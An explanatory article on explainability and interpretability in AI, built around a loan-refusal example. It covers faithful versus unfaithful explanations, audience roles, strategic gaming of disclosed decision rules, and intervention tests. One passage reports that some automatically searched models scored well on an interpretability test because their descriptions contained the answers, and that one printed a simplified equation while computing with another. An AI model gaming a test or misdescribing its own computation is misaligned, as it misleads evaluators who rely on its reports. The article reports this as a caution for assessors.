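# Explainability and interpretability in AI: faithfulness to causes and information gained by an agent

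## What explainability and interpretability mean

Explainability and interpretability are properties people want in artificial intelligence systems whose workings are hard to follow. Most such systems are built by machine learning, in which a training program adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit example data, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. When such a system turns down a loan, flags a tumour or rates a defendant as dangerous, the people affected often want to know why. Roughly, explainability concerns whether the system can supply the cause of its output, and interpretability concerns whether a particular person learns something useful. Many researchers treat the two words as synonyms, and those who separate them disagree about which word goes with which property.

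A system can do well on one property and badly on the other, and a very small example is enough to show it.

### A loan model

A lender's model receives two facts about each applicant: whether their debt is high and whether their income is low. The model refuses an applicant exactly when debt is high, regardless of income. Half of all applicants have high debt, half have low income, and 90 percent have both or neither. These figures determine the breakdown for 100 typical applicants.

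| | Low income | Adequate income |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 45 refused | 5 refused |
| Debt not high | 5 accepted | 45 accepted |

Suppose the system attaches a reason to each refusal. "Refused for high debt" is faithful because it matches what produced the output. "Refused for low income" is not faithful, even though 45 of the 50 refused applicants have low income and predicting the model's decisions from income alone would be right for 90 of 100 applicants. Raising an applicant's income without changing their debt never alters the decision, whereas clearing the debt turns a refusal into an acceptance even if income stays the same. An applicant who believes the income explanation, takes a second job and reapplies with the same debt will be refused again.

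### Five definitions

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) proposed asking to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is. They acknowledge that others had already wanted the audience named, but they developed a vocabulary for the idea. They use "machine learning system" to cover the model or models, the training data, the interface and the documentation. They define six roles for the agents who build the system, use it, audit it or are affected by its decisions. An agent is usually a person, though a machine can fill most of the roles.

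| Term | Meaning in 2018 | Describes | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Information from the system that outlines "the cause and reason" for an output | The system's product | The sentence "refused for high debt" |
| Interpretation | The understanding of the cause that an agent gains from an explanation | The agent | The applicant's new belief that debt led to the refusal |
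| Explainability | The level to which the system can provide "clarification for the cause" of its outputs | The system | The ability to attach a correct reason to every refusal |
| Transparency | The level to which the system provides information about its workings, structure and training data | The system | Publication of the rule and of the records behind it |
| Interpretability | The level to which an agent gains, and can use, the information in explanations and in whatever transparency provides | The system and the agent together | What this applicant learns from the letter and the published rule, and can do with it |

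An explanation answers a question about an output, while transparency is disclosure about a model's internals, which can exist even when nobody has asked about an output. A lender could publish every parameter of a large neural network without giving a reason for a single refusal, or could keep the model secret and truthfully print "high debt" on each refusal letter. Some agents have access to only one of the two. Tomsett and colleagues note that only transparency matters to people whose old loan records trained the model, because they may never see an output.

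Interpretation and interpretability differ more than their shared root suggests. An interpretation is an understanding of the cause, and it comes from explanations. Interpretability is defined in terms of "information", with no mention of causes. That information comes from two sources, and the agent must be able to use it. Someone who reads the lender's published rule but never receives a letter has no interpretation in the 2018 sense, yet the system may be highly interpretable to that person. The shift from "cause" to "information" creates problems when an explanation is false.

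Three of the definitions use the word "level", which implies that these properties come in degrees, as Tomsett and colleagues also say. They consider their account of interpretability compatible with an earlier proposal by Dhurandhar and colleagues, which ties interpretability to how well a target agent, human or machine, performs a specific task.

### What the 2018 wording leaves out

Tomsett and colleagues (2018) write of "the cause" of a decision but never use the phrase "causally faithful". That phrase appears in more recent work such as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), where it means that an interpretation accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. The underlying concern is older. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model, trained on human players' comments,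 put the strategy into words. Lipton warned that these words "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear". It seems fair to read Tomsett and colleagues' "the cause" as "the actual cause", since clarifying something that was not the cause would be of little use. But this is an interpretation, and their definition gives no test for distinguishing the actual cause from something that was not the cause.

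The definition of interpretability also contains no time limit. It covers an agent who can use the information only after a month of study as well as one who can use it in ten seconds. Lipton, whose taxonomy Tomsett and colleagues cite for both explanation and transparency, did set a limit. He suggested that, in the strictest sense, a transparent model is one whose every calculation a person could step through in "reasonable" time. He conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition would keep the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. The 2018 paper discusses an agent's beliefs and goals at length, as things that vary with the agent's role, but the definition doesn't include them either.

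Two years later, much of the same team changed the wording. The glossary in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) defines "interpretable" as a property of an AI system that allows a human to understand the reasons for its output. This definition replaces the agent with a human and "the cause" with "reasons", and drops the reference to degrees. An explanation is now information that "provides reasoning around why" the system produced an output, which is looser than outlining a cause. The glossary is not necessarily a retraction, because it was written for a narrower context, in which teams of people and machines make urgent military decisions.

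Treating interpretability as a property of the system changes less than the grammar suggests. Legibility is a property of a page, but a page is legible only to people who know the script and can see well enough to read it. Similarly, the phrase "allows a human to understand" doesn't specify which human. The practical danger of applying the word to the system alone is that a developer can certify a system as interpretable without naming anyone who has understood it.

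### Clarification for whom?

To clarify something is to make it clear to somebody. If "clarification" has that sense, explainability depends on the reader. The loan system would have high explainability when an accountant reads its printed reason and none when a toddler reads the same reason, so explainability would be no different from interpretability.

Philosophy of science offers a way to distinguish the two. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that whether something explains an outcome depends on how the explaining statements relate to the outcome, not on the audience. They consider four standard accounts of scientific explanation. On the oldest, which Hempel and Oppenheim set out in the 1940s, one explains an event by deducing it from particular facts and at least one law. Adding premises or detail does not stop the deduction from being an explanation.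 Explanations that cite statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms also remain explanations when they become more complex. The paper's example is an 18-layer neural network that classifies breast tissue density in mammograms. One can deduce its classification of an image from all the network's weights, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. Hardly anyone could understand that explanation, but on this view it still explains the classification. As they put it, "you can explain things you cannot understand". Understanding depends on the person, so an engineer may follow an account that a radiologist cannot.

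Philosophers who favour pragmatic accounts object that an explanation has to stand in the right relation to its audience. On their view, a list of several million weights that enlightens nobody fails as an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues answer that most current theories of understanding make having an explanation a precondition of understanding, so a lack of understanding does not imply a lack of explanation. This shows that an explanation can exist without producing understanding, but it probably will not persuade a pragmatist who wants to reserve the word "explanation" for successful ones. Erasmus and colleagues also admit that their position lets in many bad and unsatisfying explanations.

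Their argument also proves more than the 2018 definitions require. If a complete list of weights counts, every neural network is already explainable, and explainability is no longer a matter of degree. Tomsett and colleagues were instead asking what the system itself can provide. If the loan system printed "low income" on every refusal, any analyst with access to the rule could still deduce each refusal from the applicant's debt. The refusals would be explainable in the philosophers' sense, but the system itself would be unable to clarify their cause. The argument does support a narrower point, that whether a statement gives the cause of a refusal does not depend on the reader.

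The reader still matters, because somebody has to choose the question and the level of detail. The applicant's debt, the stored number that encodes it and the currents in the lender's computer all contributed to the refusal. Erasmus and colleagues observe that a description of a mechanism usually stops at whatever level a discipline regards as unproblematic, and that level will differ between an applicant and an engineer. But once someone has settled the question and the level, "high debt" is right and "low income" is wrong for everyone. Explainability is then how well a system can state the actual causes of its outputs. The toddler's failure to understand the explanation counts against the system's interpretability for toddlers, not its explainability.

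### Information from a false explanation

A debt adviser sees hundreds of letters from the version of the system that always gives income as the reason for refusal. The adviser concludes that the model refuses people on low incomes, and from then on predicts 90% of its decisions correctly, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. Has the adviser gained information from the explanations?

Philosophers of information have argued for decades over whether information must be true. Dretske held that it must, and that false information is not information, just as a decoy duck is not a duck. Floridi makes truth part of the definition. Bar-Hillel and Carnap, whose 1952 theory was the first detailed account of the information in sentences, did not require truth and counted a false sentence with a lot of content as highly informative. Both positions cause problems for the 2018 definition of interpretability.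 If information must be true, the adviser has gained none from the letters, so the system's interpretability to the adviser is zero, even though the adviser correctly forecasts nine decisions in ten. If information can be false, a lender can make a system more interpretable by issuing well-chosen falsehoods.

Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, side with the permissive camp, and a distinction of theirs removes much of the awkwardness. Natural information rests on reliable correlation. A ringing doorbell carries natural information about a visitor because a visitor is more likely when it rings, and this remains so on the afternoon when children have rung it and run away. In symbols, a signal F carries natural information about G when

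P(G | F) > P(G | not F).

Nonnatural information depends on convention, as when three rings of a bus bell mean that the bus is full. If the driver rings three times on an empty bus, that information is false.

The adviser's letters contain both kinds. The probability of refusal is 0.9 for applicants with low income and 0.1 for the rest, so low income easily satisfies the inequality. The letters draw the adviser's attention to income, which carries a lot of natural information about the decision and so helps the adviser predict what the model will do. But by convention, "refused for low income" means that income caused the refusal, which is false, so the letters also misinform the adviser about why the model refused.

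A false statement can be more useful than a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201" is false, but it helps the caterer far more than the true statement that between 100 and 200 will come. Similarly, the lender could truthfully say "Refused on the basis of your financial record", but that would leave the adviser to guess the specific reason.

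*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper about a technique that describes a model's internal states in sentences, counts an explanation as faithful if the state it describes plays the role in producing the output that the explanation assigns to it. The same condition can be applied to input features. The explanation "refused for low income" is faithful only if income produced the refusal. Income did not, so the explanation is unfaithful, and would be even if it predicted 99 decisions in 100.

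This condition allows as broad a notion of "information" as Scarantino and Piccinini like. The adviser gains information about the outputs but does not learn what caused them, and the letters add nothing to the system's explainability. Interpretability can then be high for forecasting and low for knowing the cause, so a claim about interpretability has to state what the information is about.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction. An explanation has "ontological faithfulness" if it describes the structure that is really there, and "instrumental adequacy" if it serves a purpose such as prediction, control or communication. The paper argues that much interpretability research demonstrates instrumental adequacy but implicitly claims ontological faithfulness. One of its examples is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier,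 called a probe, to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a language model's internal states. Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much the property matters to the model's task. The model may not use a property that a probe can easily read, just as income in the loan example correlates with the lender's refusals without causing any of them.

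Instrumental adequacy also depends on who uses the explanation and for what purpose. The income letters help the adviser forecast refusals, but they don't help the applicant with the second job, who wanted to get a refusal reversed.

### Rival definitions

No single usage has become standard. Lipton concluded in 2016 that interpretability is several concepts under one name, and asked anyone who claims it to define it first. Lipton distinguished transparency, meaning how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, meaning what else the model can tell its users. The 2018 definitions by Tomsett and colleagues keep both terms but redefine transparency as the amount of information provided, whereas for Lipton it involves a person grasping the mechanism. Publishing a model's ten million parameters therefore makes it more transparent in the 2018 sense but not in Lipton's. Because Lipton's sense depends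 on a person's understanding, Lipton could also say that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes interpretable models from explanations of black boxes. An interpretable model has a form its designers constrained, for instance to a few short rules, so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know of the domain. An explanation is a second model, built afterwards to imitate a black box. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends building interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

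The loan model's problem also arises in the courts, which is part of the case for that advice. COMPAS is a proprietary program that predicts whether people in the US justice system will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that criminal history and age correlate with race, so a model that uses only those two could produce the same pattern. "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" might then match the predictions well but misdescribe the calculation. An imitation that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong about the output in the other 10 percent of cases. It may also use the wrong features, even when every output matches. If debt and income agreed in every case, "low income" would fit every refusal even if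 the loan model didn't use income. Rudin proposes calling such imitations "summaries of predictions".

Rudin goes further and holds that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", since a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. This is true only of explanations that try to cover everything the model does. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to return the absolute value of a number. "It returns its input" is exactly right for positive inputs and simpler than the full rule. Rudin's concern still matters in practice, because users of a real black box often cannot tell where a partial explanation stops being accurate.

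For Erasmus and colleagues, interpretation means turning an explanation into a more understandable one. If the loan system printed "refused: field 7 above threshold", replacing "field 7" with "debt" would be an interpretation in their sense. In the 2018 sense, the interpretation is what forms in the applicant's mind afterwards. Erasmus and colleagues' definition shows where faithfulness can be lost. Swapping a label loses nothing, but many of the methods they classify as interpretation approximate a complicated function with a simple one that behaves similarly but may do so for different reasons.

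Some authors don't distinguish the two terms, and others reverse them. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, equates interpretability with explainability and defines it as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, which combines the cause and the observer's understanding in one measure. Miller separates both from justification, an argument that a decision is good. For example, "People with heavy debts default more often" might justify the lender's rule, but no applicant would learn from it which rule the lender used. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) nearly swaps the 2018 terms, using explainability for the human user's ability to understand the agent's logic and interpretability to describe the logic itself.

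The literature still disagreed about the two terms in 2026. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations come about, finds three positions: that interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, that explainable models are interpretable by default, and that the words mean the same. Zhong's own definitions are fairly close to those of 2018. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make an outcome understandable. The word "intended" answers the puzzle about clarification well, since an account can be intended to clarify an outcome and fail. But Zhong states that these capacities guarantee neither fidelity nor causal validity, and leaves both to separate evaluation. A loan system that gives "low income" as the reason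 in every letter, whatever caused the decision, could therefore qualify as explainable.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines the terms differently, with interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and explainability as the ability to map that understanding onto existing knowledge of the field. By these definitions, Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant, because interpretability concerns the form of the law. Someone interprets the loan model by finding that it compares one input with a threshold, and explains it by recognising that input as household debt and connecting debt with default.

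Gambhir and colleagues define explanation as building on interpretation, so they conclude that models that are explainable but not interpretable do not, in general, exist. Under the 2018 definitions, "explainable but not interpretable" describes an ordinary refusal letter that states the true cause in legal language the applicant cannot follow. Gambhir and colleagues say their definitions match common usage in the AI community, but leave open whether those definitions are good.

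## Decide who must understand, for what purpose and in how much time

In the 2018 sense, a system has a level of interpretability only relative to a specified agent. The assessor's first job is therefore to write down, before seeing any results, who the agent is, what they have to find out and how long they have. A developer who shows an explanation to fifty assorted people and chooses the audience afterwards can nearly always find a group that understood it, often other developers. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) observe in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that many interpretability methods have no stated user and end up most understandable to the people who build them.

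*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites studies in which explanations that did not suit their readers led to misplaced reliance on the system, even though the evidence in them was correct.

### Six roles

Tomsett and colleagues sort agents by what they do in relation to the system.

| Role | What the agent does | What the agent wants | Does explainability matter? | Does transparency matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
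| Creator | Builds or owns the system | Better performance, which may mean accuracy, efficiency, safety or less bias | Yes | Yes |
| Operator | Gives the system inputs and receives its outputs | To enter the right data and pass on useful information | Yes | If good queries require knowledge of the internals |
| Executor | Makes the decision that the output informs | To decide well | Yes | Rarely, unless the executor is also the operator |
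| Decision-subject | Lives with the decision | To know why, and perhaps to challenge or change it | Yes | In some cases |
| Data-subject | Has personal data in the training set | Privacy, and knowledge of how the data affects other people | No | Yes |
| Examiner | Audits or investigates the system | To check that it is safe and lawful, or to reconstruct a past decision | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns record what Tomsett and colleagues inferred from each role's goals, without running an experiment. One agent can hold several roles at once. For example, a driver who plans a route on a phone is the operator, executor and decision-subject.

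Examiners are the hardest group to satisfy. They may arrive months after an output and want the explanation that the system gave at the time. If the system has to generate that explanation again, Tomsett and colleagues say it should be identical to the original. An examiner who wants to try "what if" variations also needs the system to respond as it would have when it produced the output, which is hard to arrange when a model keeps learning from new data.

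### The loan scenario, role by role

One of the paper's six scenarios is a loan application. The system's creators are the lender and its staff, or an outside software company if the lender bought the system. They want it to predict defaults better. They need both explanations and access to the internals, because the system could print "low income" on every letter while basing its decisions on debt, and someone who saw only the letters would not notice.

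The operators are the employees who deal with customers. Tomsett and colleagues give the role of executor to more senior staff, who set the business logic that turns a risk score into a decision. The operators only tell the applicant the result, but they still need to understand enough to notice a mistyped debt figure. A senior manager needs to know whether the refusals as a whole follow the lender's policy.

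The applicant is the decision-subject and may want to know what to change to get a lower risk score. The data-subjects are earlier applicants and anyone else whose data the lender has obtained, which probably includes most users of financial services. They may ask the lender to delete their records. Deletion immediately changes a nearest-neighbour model, which compares each new case with stored old ones, but it may not change a neural network, which keeps its learned weights until somebody retrains it. Staff of the financial regulator and the ombudsman are the examiners, although the paper's list mistakenly labels them "Executors".

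Designers have built different explanations for some of these people. In a credit approval example, *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) gives data scientists the rules behind the ratings and gives loan officers typical past customers for comparison. It gives customers the factors that would reverse the decision if changed.

### Who decides on a treatment?

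In the medical scenario, a doctor enters a patient's data and the system suggests a diagnosis or possible treatments. The software company and its medical collaborators are the system's creators, medical professionals are its operators, and the patient is the decision-subject. Other patients and participants in past studies are data-subjects. A professional body such as the UK's General Medical Council would be the examiner.

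Tomsett and colleagues disagreed about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor. The doctor decides which options to put forward, and an examiner would hold the doctor responsible for them. But the patient chooses whether to have the treatment. If the patient is a child or is not of sound mind, a parent, guardian or attorney may choose instead. Tomsett and colleagues list both the patient and medical professionals as executors and call the role debatable.

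Identifying the decision before the person removes most of the difficulty. Suresh and colleagues' account of the same case implies two decisions, the doctor's about what to prescribe and the patient's about whether to go ahead. A list of the symptoms that favoured one diagnosis may be all the doctor needs, but it might not help a terminally ill patient choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one, even if the patient understands every item.

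### When goals conflict

An explanation that helps an applicant can cost the lender money. Someone who learns that the model refuses people for high debt may pay the debt off, or may move it onto a relative's credit card for a month and move it back once the loan arrives. Either step turns a refusal into an acceptance, but only repayment makes the loan safer.

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, treat the problem as a game. Each user has a true value X and wants the algorithm to act as if it were X + Θ, where Θ is the exaggeration the user would like. The designer wants to sort users into groups by X alone. The price of transparency is a ratio:

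price = designer's error when the algorithm is public ÷ designer's error when it is secret

A price of 1 means that publication does not increase the designer's error. In equilibrium, users exaggerate less than they want to, and the designer discounts their reports accordingly. If X and Θ follow independent normal distributions with equal variance, the formulas imply that users add about 62 percent of Θ and that the designer's error in sorting them into two groups rises by almost half. The model makes the designer's task much easier by assuming that the designer knows, statistically, how much users misreport.

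*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya that measured how much a model's predictive performance falls when people know its decision rule. The 1,557 participants used a smartphone app that imitated digital credit products, which score borrowers by how they use their phones. Participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When the researchers disclosed the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23 percent on average. Models built to account for how hard each behaviour was to fake lost about 8 percent. Participants found it easier, for example, to send extra texts than to arrange incoming calls.

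The 23 percent figure doesn't easily justify secrecy by a lender, because paying off debt improves a borrower's finances, whereas sending more texts doesn't make anybody richer. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) build on that difference in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*. In their example, a bank tells a customer she will get the loan if she cuts her credit card debt by 20 percent. When she does, she pays less interest and is more likely to repay, so the bank profits too. On synthetic data and on real lending and credit card data, their explanations and decision policies earned the decision maker more than several alternatives did.

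This result should worry an applicant for two reasons. First, among the changes that an applicant would find worth making, the method recommends the one that benefits the lender most, even if an easier change would also secure the loan. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the more demanding change is likely to leave the applicant better off in the long run. That may be true, but an applicant who needs a car next week might prefer the easier one. Second, they assume that people with a given financial profile are as likely to repay after people have reacted to the explanation as before. The trick with the relative's credit card breaks that assumption, because the debt no longer appears in the borrower's profile but the borrower still owes it.

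Tomsett and colleagues suggest that owners manage such conflicts by giving each role its own level of access, for instance by withholding examples that would reveal other people's data. This is sensible for privacy, but it lets the lender decide how much the applicant finds out. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts require of loan explanations, acknowledges that the bank's interests may oppose the customer's, but assumes that the bank explains itself voluntarily and truthfully. An assessor can't rely on this assumption. The specification should state the agent's goal and leave the provider's reasons for explaining to another document.

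### A role does not fix what someone knows or needs

Suresh and colleagues accept that roles have been useful, but object that they don't separate a person's expertise from their needs. A framework that describes creators as machine learning experts who need debugging tools has no obvious place for an auditor who wants the same detail but lacks the same training. A doctor and a patient can both be executors, although their medical knowledge differs greatly. People's needs also change as they get used to a system, while their role stays the same.

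Their alternative describes knowledge and needs separately, and divides knowledge into three types. Formal knowledge comes from study, instrumental knowledge from practice with tools, and personal knowledge from a person's life and culture. Each type can concern machine learning, the domain of the data, or the "milieu", meaning the physical and social surroundings in which people meet the system. For a lender's model, the nine combinations might look like this.

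| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training | Use of standard modelling software | Tricks learned by tuning models |
| Lending | Theories of credit risk | Experience with older scoring software | Memories of earlier refusals |
| Milieu | The history of discrimination in housing | Familiarity with recommendation algorithms | Life in a neighbourhood that banks avoid |

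Needs come in three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. The middle level has seven shorter-term objectives, such as improving a model, justifying an action or contesting a decision. The bottom level has five tasks that a person can carry out directly, such as assessing whether a prediction is reliable. The same task can serve several objectives. For example, an applicant might look for discriminatory behaviour to contest a refusal, while a loan officer might look for it to decide how much weight to give the score.

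The separation matters most for people whom a role-based model treats alike. For example, one of two rejected mortgage applicants with identical finances might want to know what to change. The other lives in a redlined neighbourhood, where lenders have historically refused mortgages because of the location, and wants to challenge the decision. Telling the second applicant that an extra $3,000 of income would have been enough puts the burden on them to change. Suresh and colleagues argue that evidence of arbitrary or discriminatory behaviour by the algorithm would be more useful to such a person.

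To test their vocabulary, Suresh and colleagues used it to classify 58 papers on interpretability, with at least two of them coding each paper. Every category appeared more than once. Improving a model appeared in 21 papers and justifying actions in 21, possibly with some overlap, while contesting a decision appeared in seven and understanding how one's own data is used in six. The sample excluded papers that introduced a technique without discussing its users, so the wider literature may neglect applicants and data-subjects even more. Suresh and colleagues also warn that "personal knowledge" and "milieu" are broad enough to need splitting later, as roles did.

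The criticism is right about knowledge but a little unfair to Tomsett and colleagues about goals, because they offered roles as a guide to an agent's likely beliefs and goals and said that one agent could hold several roles. An assessor who uses only the newer framework's grid of knowledge types could overlook earlier borrowers, who never see an output, or the senior staff who set the policy that the employee at the desk announces. Roles help identify these people, so it is sensible to start with roles and then ask separately what each person knows and needs.

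Researchers still classify audiences by role, but have added some of the missing detail. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) reduce the roles to developers, operators, validators and subjects, and list each role's domain knowledge, technical knowledge and goal. They warn against relying on professional titles, yet they rate subjects, such as patients and customers, low on both kinds of knowledge, which would misdescribe a credit analyst who applies for a mortgage.

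People in the same job can differ just as much in the explanations they need. Workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reported that a single explanation could slow down experts and give trainees too little information. One participant complained that existing systems treated everyone the same, and sketched two separate designs.

### The reader's habits, patience and purpose

*Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning* (Schneider and Handali, 2019) proposes gathering four kinds of information about a reader: prior knowledge, decision information, preferences and purpose. Prior knowledge covers both machine learning and the task, much as in the grid above.

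Decision information is what the reader would use to make the same decision. Two doctors may know the same medicine and still rely on different symptoms. Knowing what a reader would rely on suggests where they will misread an explanation. For example, an applicant who believes that loans depend on salary may read "refused because of your financial record" as referring to their salary.

But adapting an explanation to such habits can make it false. Schneider and Handali give the example of a bird picture. A standard method highlights the body as the area that contributed most to the classification, while a version personalised for people who look at heads highlights the head. If the model would not have reached the same answer from the head, the personalised version is unfaithful, even though it is easy to accept. Similarly, an applicant who expects salary to decide a loan might be told that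 the reason was low income when the model relied on something else. A designer can safely use a reader's habits to choose among faithful explanations, or to decide which misunderstanding to prevent.

A reader's preferences include the level of detail, the form of presentation, and how much time and effort they want to spend. The specification should state how much time they have, which may differ from how much they want to spend. For example, someone willing to study a letter for an hour may have only five minutes to respond at a bank counter.

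The purpose of an explanation is what it will be used for. Schneider and Handali add persuasion to the purposes they found in earlier work. Suresh and colleagues also found persuasion in their survey but excluded it because a company imposes it on the reader. They seem to be right to exclude it when judging interpretability. A lender's letter that persuades applicants to stop complaining may serve the lender well, but it is no evidence that the applicants have learned anything.

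Schneider and Handali point out that questions about a reader take effort to answer and may touch on sensitive matters such as cognitive ability. An assessor can avoid much of this intrusion by specifying a kind of reader, such as first-time borrowers with no financial training, and recruiting people who fit.

### Machine agents

Machines as well as people can fill the 2018 roles. Programs built on language models now carry out whole data analyses, which requires them to read other models. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) design statistical models for these programs to read.

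Their test of interpretability gives a language model a printed description of a fitted model and nothing else, then asks a question with a checkable answer. In one example the description is an equation:

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

The reader correctly predicted the output from given inputs but failed to identify which input would produce a given output, although the equation contains everything needed for both answers.

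The score is the share of such questions answered correctly. TabPFN, a neural network that predicts very well, scored 0.17, while ordinary linear regression scored 0.69. An automated search produced a model that scored 0.71 and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN. Singh and colleagues gave a library of ten such models to four data-analysis programs. The quality of the programs' analyses improved by 8 to 73 percent, as measured by another language model that compared them with experts' work. The strongest program, which had the least room to improve, gained the least.

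Scores from machine readers can mislead an assessor. Some of the models that the search produced scored well because their descriptions contained answers to the test questions. The researchers discovered this by asking new questions. The model that scored 0.71 prints a simplified equation but predicts with a more precise one, so a reader can do well on the questions without seeing the actual calculation. Singh and colleagues leave open whether people would find these descriptions easy to read, so a high score is evidence about language models only. A specification for a machine agent should name the model and version, the text it receives and whether it can run code.

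*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) uses "agentic interpretability" to mean that an LLM builds a model of what a human user understands during a conversation and adapts its explanations accordingly. The agent who must understand is still the human.

### One refusal, two specifications

A specification should state the exact question the agent has to answer, because an explanation can answer one question but not a closely related one. Survey participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) saw a credit applicant whom an AI system had scored 36 and declined, along with a chart of how each factor had contributed to the score. They judged whether such charts gave them enough information to answer particular questions. Such a chart can show which factor lowered the score most, but changing that factor might not be enough for approval.

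Suppose the lender from the loan example refuses an applicant with high debt and a low income, and writes "refused for high debt" in the letter. The applicant complains to the ombudsman. The table sets out one specification for the applicant and another for the ombudsman's investigator. Their details are invented but realistic.

| | Applicant | Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Decision-subject | Examiner |
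| Knowledge | Own finances and one earlier refusal; no training in lending or machine learning; believes that salary decides | Credit regulation and older scoring software; no training in machine learning |
| Material received | The letter | The letter, the lender's rule, past decisions, and a working copy of the model from the day of the refusal |
| Question | "What could I change so that this lender accepts me?" | "Did debt cause this refusal, and do the lender's other letters give true reasons?" |
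| Purpose | To choose between paying off debt and taking a second job | To decide whether to uphold the complaint |
| Time | Ten minutes, alone | Two working days |
| Success | Chooses to pay off the debt, and recognises that extra income alone would lead to another refusal | Correctly predicts the decision on 20 test applications in which debt and income point in opposite directions, and picks out every false reason in a sample of letters |

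The investigator's test uses unusual applications, where debt and income point to opposite decisions, because somebody who wrongly believes that income decides the outcome will get every one wrong. On the lender's ordinary records, the same person would meet a pass mark of 90 percent.

The applicant's test is easier, and the letter may well be enough to pass it. An assessor would decide in advance what share of readers must succeed, then give the letter to many people who fit the description. But suppose this applicant paid off the debt last month and thinks the lender's records are out of date. The applicant's role, knowledge and ten minutes are unchanged, but they now need to know which debt figure the lender used and when the lender got it. A letter that says only "refused for high debt" doesn't tell them.

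## Test whether an explanation states the real causes

The ombudsman's investigator has a letter that reads "refused for high debt" and a working copy of the lender's model. To find out whether debt caused the refusal, the investigator has to change the application and run the model again, because rereading the letter cannot show this.

This is an intervention: changing one factor while holding the others fixed, to see whether the output changes. A sound test takes five steps.

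1. Turn the explanation into a causal claim. "Refused for high debt" becomes "if this applicant's debt had not been high and nothing else had differed, the model would have accepted".
2. Choose a change that would expose the claim if it were false. To test a letter that blames income, raise the income and leave the debt alone. Improving both would produce an acceptance whichever reason was true.
3. Hold the other inputs fixed, but let the system recalculate anything it derives from the changed one, such as a ratio of debt to income.
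4. Compare the outputs before and after.
5. Repeat the comparison on other applicants and, if the system's answers vary from run to run, on the same applicant.

In the loan model, changing whether an applicant's debt is high always reverses the decision, while changing only their income never does, even though most refused applicants have low incomes.

The loan model always gives the same answer to the same application, but a language model that assesses loans may not. If it refuses a particular application in 60 percent of runs, two runs on identical text will disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Comparing one run before a change with one run after it therefore gives almost no evidence of the change's effect, so the tester has to compare refusal rates over many runs. If raising the income lowers the rate from 60 to 50 percent, 100 runs of each version are too few to rule out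 chance, but 1,000 of each are plenty.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause. A second lender might refuse anyone who has high debt or a low income. If an applicant has both, clearing the debt leaves the refusal in place, and so does raising the income. A tester who stopped there would conclude that neither mattered. Only changing both together reveals the rule. A single change that has no effect shows only that the output didn't depend on that factor alone in that case. The evidence that the earlier loan model ignores income is stronger, because changing income has no effect at any level of debt.

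### Causes inside the model

High debt on the application form is a cause in the input. A neural network also converts the form into successive layers of internal numbers, called activations, and a tester with access to them can intervene there too. One common technique is activation patching. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The experimenter runs the model on "Rome is the capital of", copies the activation at one layer and one word from that run into the Paris run, and checks whether the answer becomes "Italy". With x for the original text, x′ for the alternative and h for the chosen activation, the effect of the patch is

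d( M(x), M(x; h(x) ← h(x′)) ),

where M gives the model's output and d measures the difference between two outputs.

A loan applicant who wants a refusal reversed needs to know which inputs caused it, because the applicant can't directly change the network's activations. An engineer repairing the network needs to know the internal causes. The explanation "Refused for high debt" in a refusal letter can be true whether the network keeps the debt figure in one place or spreads it over many layers, so confirming the explanation doesn't show how the network produced the refusal.

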